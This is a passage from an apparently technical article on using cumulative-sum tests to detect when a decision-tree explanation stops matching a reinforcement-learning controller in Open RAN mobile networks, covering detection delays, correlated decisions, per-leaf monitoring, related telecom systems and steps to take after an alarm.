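Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the approximate delay as the threshold divided by the average rise per observation after the change. At 90 percent agreement, the average rise is

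0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207,

so the alarm comes after roughly 14.7/0.0207 ≈ 710 decisions, or about three minutes. Larger falls trigger it sooner.

| Agreement after the change | Average change in the sum per decision | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | −0.002 | Alarms are rare |
| 90% | +0.021 | 710 decisions, 3 minutes |
| 80% | +0.095 | 154 decisions, 39 seconds |
| 50% | +0.320 | 46 decisions, 12 seconds |

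The test is unlikely to detect a fall in agreement if agreement stays above about 92.8 percent, because the sum then tends to return to zero. Engineers who want to detect smaller falls can replace the 90 percent in the formula with a higher figure, but alarms will then be slower.

Three minutes is acceptable for an explanation because engineers use the tree to understand behaviour over minutes or hours, not to approve individual decisions. Three minutes would be far too slow to protect customers from a bad policy in such a fast loop.

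The limit of one false alarm a week is also very cautious. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the exact average number of observations between false alarms for similar tests in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. In one case, the logarithm rule guarantees only about 130, but the actual average was 29,249. For the fidelity monitor, a standard approximation gives more than a year between false alarms. A threshold of about 10.5 would reduce this to about a week and shorten the detection delay to about 510 decisions, or just over two minutes.

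Real delays can be much longer than the theoretical minimum. Itkin applied the same theory to software that detects when a language model starts making things up. The minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (pieces of text), but the best detectors took 11 to 13 and caught fewer than a third of the cases. Most of the gap arose because the detectors' scores captured only part of the available evidence. A fidelity monitor observes agreement directly, so it should come closer to the minimum if its 95 percent baseline is right.

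### When decisions are not independent

All these figures assume that each comparison is independent of the ones before it, which is unrealistic at four decisions a second. The state of a cell barely changes in 250 milliseconds, so if the tree disagrees with the policy once, it will probably disagree again at the next step.

Suppose a cell enters a state that the tree has always handled badly and stays there for six seconds. The tree disagrees with the policy 24 times in a row. The sum crosses 14.7 after 22 disagreements, or 5.5 seconds, and triggers an alarm even if agreement over the whole day is still 95 percent. If decisions were independent, a run of 22 disagreements would almost never happen.

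Mousavi and Reynolds show that, in the case above, a correlation of only 0.10 between neighbouring observations cut the average gap between false alarms from 29,249 observations to 12,661. A correlation of 0.50 cut it to 2,271.

Correlation also means that each comparison adds less information. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives the factor by which it inflates the variance of a related test as roughly

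1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …),

where ρₕ is the correlation between observations h steps apart. If ρ₁ is 0.9 and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, the factor is 19. In that case, 710 comparisons contain about as much information as 37 independent ones.

A higher threshold controls false alarms but makes the test slower to detect a real change. Comparing the models only once every ten seconds makes the observations more independent, but 710 comparisons then take almost two hours. Mousavi and Reynolds developed a test that takes the previous observation into account, which worked better than adjusting the ordinary test's threshold.

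Setting the threshold from realistic data may be the most practical option. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitors the decisions of language models and sets alarm levels by simulation, so that at most 5 percent of data streams without a shift raise an alarm. As with the drift index, an operator could use whole recorded days, keeping the decisions in their original order to preserve the correlation between them.

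### Failures in rarely used leaves

The overall agreement rate can hide a complete failure in one part of the tree. Suppose 1 percent of decisions reach a certain leaf, and the tree's agreement with the policy there falls from 95 percent to zero. Overall agreement falls only from 95 to 94.05 percent. The cumulative sum still tends to return to zero, so the monitor may never raise an alarm.

Burger found a similar effect when imitating a classifier with a simple model near chosen points. The average squared error in the regions closest to these points was 0.109, about twice the overall error of 0.054. These regions contained only 4.3 percent of the test samples, so the overall error mostly reflected regions that the explanation was not about.

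Operators can avoid this by running a separate test for each leaf. In a test for a fall in agreement from 95 to 50 percent, each disagreement adds ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3, to the leaf's score, and each agreement subtracts about 0.64. A leaf that disagrees with the policy every time crosses the threshold of 14.7 after seven decisions, which takes about three minutes if the network reaches the leaf about once every 25 seconds. Each decision updates only one leaf's test, so under the same assumptions the whole tree still produces no more than about one false alarm a week.

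Some leaves have too few records for a reliable baseline. Among 10,000 stored states, a leaf that covers one decision in 1,000 has about ten examples, so a score of nine out of ten is only a rough estimate. Engineers could combine such leaves with neighbouring ones that recommend similar actions.

A leaf's importance also depends on how much harm could result if engineers relied on a wrong explanation. In this invented example, the engineers provide the harm scores.

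| Leaf | Share of decisions | Agreement | Harm per mismatch | Harm per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 94% | 96% | 1 | 38 |
| Busy broadband | 5% | 80% | 5 | 50 |
| Emergency calls during overload | 1% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is high, at 94.2 percent, but almost all the potential harm comes from the bottom row. Weights like those in Metis could replace the engineers' scores, but they come from the policy's own estimates of future reward, and retraining may change them. Fixed weights make scores from different months comparable.

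Live monitoring cannot test a leaf that the network never reaches. If severe overloads happen twice a year, a mismatch may first show up during an emergency, when engineers most need the explanation. Replaying stored overload states after every update would reveal it earlier. These states should come from real records or a realistic simulation, because adding random noise to real states can produce impossible ones, such as a queue with a negative number of packets. When Burger created artificial census records this way, 73 percent were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses.

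Changes in traffic can also raise the tree's agreement with the policy without making the tree any better. Burger recommends comparing a surrogate with a simple reference, such as a constant prediction. Suppose a policy chooses its most common action 90 percent of the time and the tree matches the policy 95 percent of the time. The tree makes half as many errors as a constant prediction of the common action. If quieter traffic raises the common action's share to 97 percent and the tree's agreement to 96 percent, the tree now makes more errors than the constant prediction, even though its agreement has risen.

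### Related systems in telecoms

As of December 2026, no published research appears to describe a live mobile network that monitors the fidelity of its explanations in this way, though an operator or vendor may be doing so privately. Lu and colleagues identify three main lines of work on explaining reinforcement learning in Open RAN: explaining the actions of trained policies, using explanations during training, and building policies that people can read. They do not list monitoring whether an explanation remains accurate as a main line of work.

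The closest design is in *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025), which proposes running a tree-based checker alongside the capacity-sharing controller from *EXPLORA*. The checker uses a user's KPIs to predict which service the user belongs to. If its predictions are wrong, or conflict for similar data, the controller may no longer be treating the services as it did in training. The checker was correct for 82 percent of samples with the broadband-first controller and 91 percent with the low-delay one.

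Those results come from emulated traffic, and the team used a generative model to add samples for the broadband-first controller. The checker uses only KPIs and doesn't compare its own choice of action with the controller's, so it could detect a change in the policy only after the change had affected the KPIs.

*XAI-on-RAN* (2025) proposes an xApp that scores its own explanations. The xApp makes one prediction from all its inputs and another from only the most important ones. If the first is 50 Mbit/s and the second is 46 Mbit/s, the score is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92. An operator could apply a cumulative-sum test to these scores, but the scores measure how well a list of inputs accounts for one prediction, not how well a tree matches a policy.

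*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) monitors the fidelity of a digital twin, rather than an explanation, while the controller runs. When two xApps request different transmission powers for the same cell, the twin predicts which compromise will work best. After each decision, the software compares the prediction with the actual result and updates a running average of the error. If the average exceeds a limit, the software uses the setting that has worked best so far instead of relying on the twin.

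In simulation, the team gave the twin the wrong transmission power for neighbouring cells, a fault similar to a surrogate receiving wrong data. Without the fidelity check, a 10-decibel error left the average score, which combines throughput and power use, 11.19 points below that of the best possible setting. The check reduced this gap to 0.55 points. The software automatically resumes using the twin once it is accurate again.

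### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to withdraw the explanation. The dashboard should hide the tree or mark it as out of date, and any software that uses the tree to check or override actions should stop doing so. If only one leaf has failed, engineers can withdraw that branch and keep the rest. They should also review conclusions they drew from the tree since the mismatch began. A rough estimate of when it began is the last time the cumulative sum was at zero.

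The alarm alone is no reason to switch off the controller, because the policy may be working well in a way that the old tree does not describe. The policy may also have been failing for weeks while the tree still matched it perfectly. Engineers therefore have to check the policy separately, using SLA violations, other KPIs and a drift test designed for controllers. If the operator let the controller act alone partly because engineers could read the tree, the operator should set tighter limits on the controller's actions until a new tree is ready.

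Before refitting the tree, engineers should run the tests for the three causes. If the tree has been receiving minute-long averages, a new tree fitted to them will learn to compensate for the averaging. Agreement with the policy may recover somewhat, but the new rules will describe both the policy and the faulty feed. In that case, engineers should restore the data feed and keep the old tree.

If the operator has retrained the policy, the old policy's recorded actions are no longer correct labels, so engineers need to run the new policy on both old and recent states and fit a tree to its actions. If only the traffic has changed, they can keep the existing records and add examples from the states where the tree predicted the policy's actions poorly.

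A refitted tree also needs a test before release. Saeed and colleagues accept a model update only if it does significantly better on new held-out data and loses no more than five percentage points on earlier data. Otherwise, they keep the previous version. An operator could apply the same rule to trees. Suppose that in 48 held-out states only one of the two trees matches the current policy, and that in 30 of those it is the new tree. If the trees were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 6 percent of the time, which is below the 10 percent limit that Saeed and colleagues use. A strict rule can reject useful updates, and on one of their larger models it left accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of rival methods. If neither tree passes, engineers should leave the explanation switched off.

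After releasing a new tree, engineers have to reset the sum to zero and recalculate the steps from the new baseline. If the new tree agrees with the policy on 92 percent of decisions but the steps are still based on 95, the sum will keep rising and trigger false alarms.

A temporary event may not require a new tree. If agreement falls during a festival and recovers afterwards, engineers can restore the old tree once they have used the fixed replay set to confirm that the policy has not changed. They should keep the festival states for the next refit, since the tree will probably fail in the same way next year.
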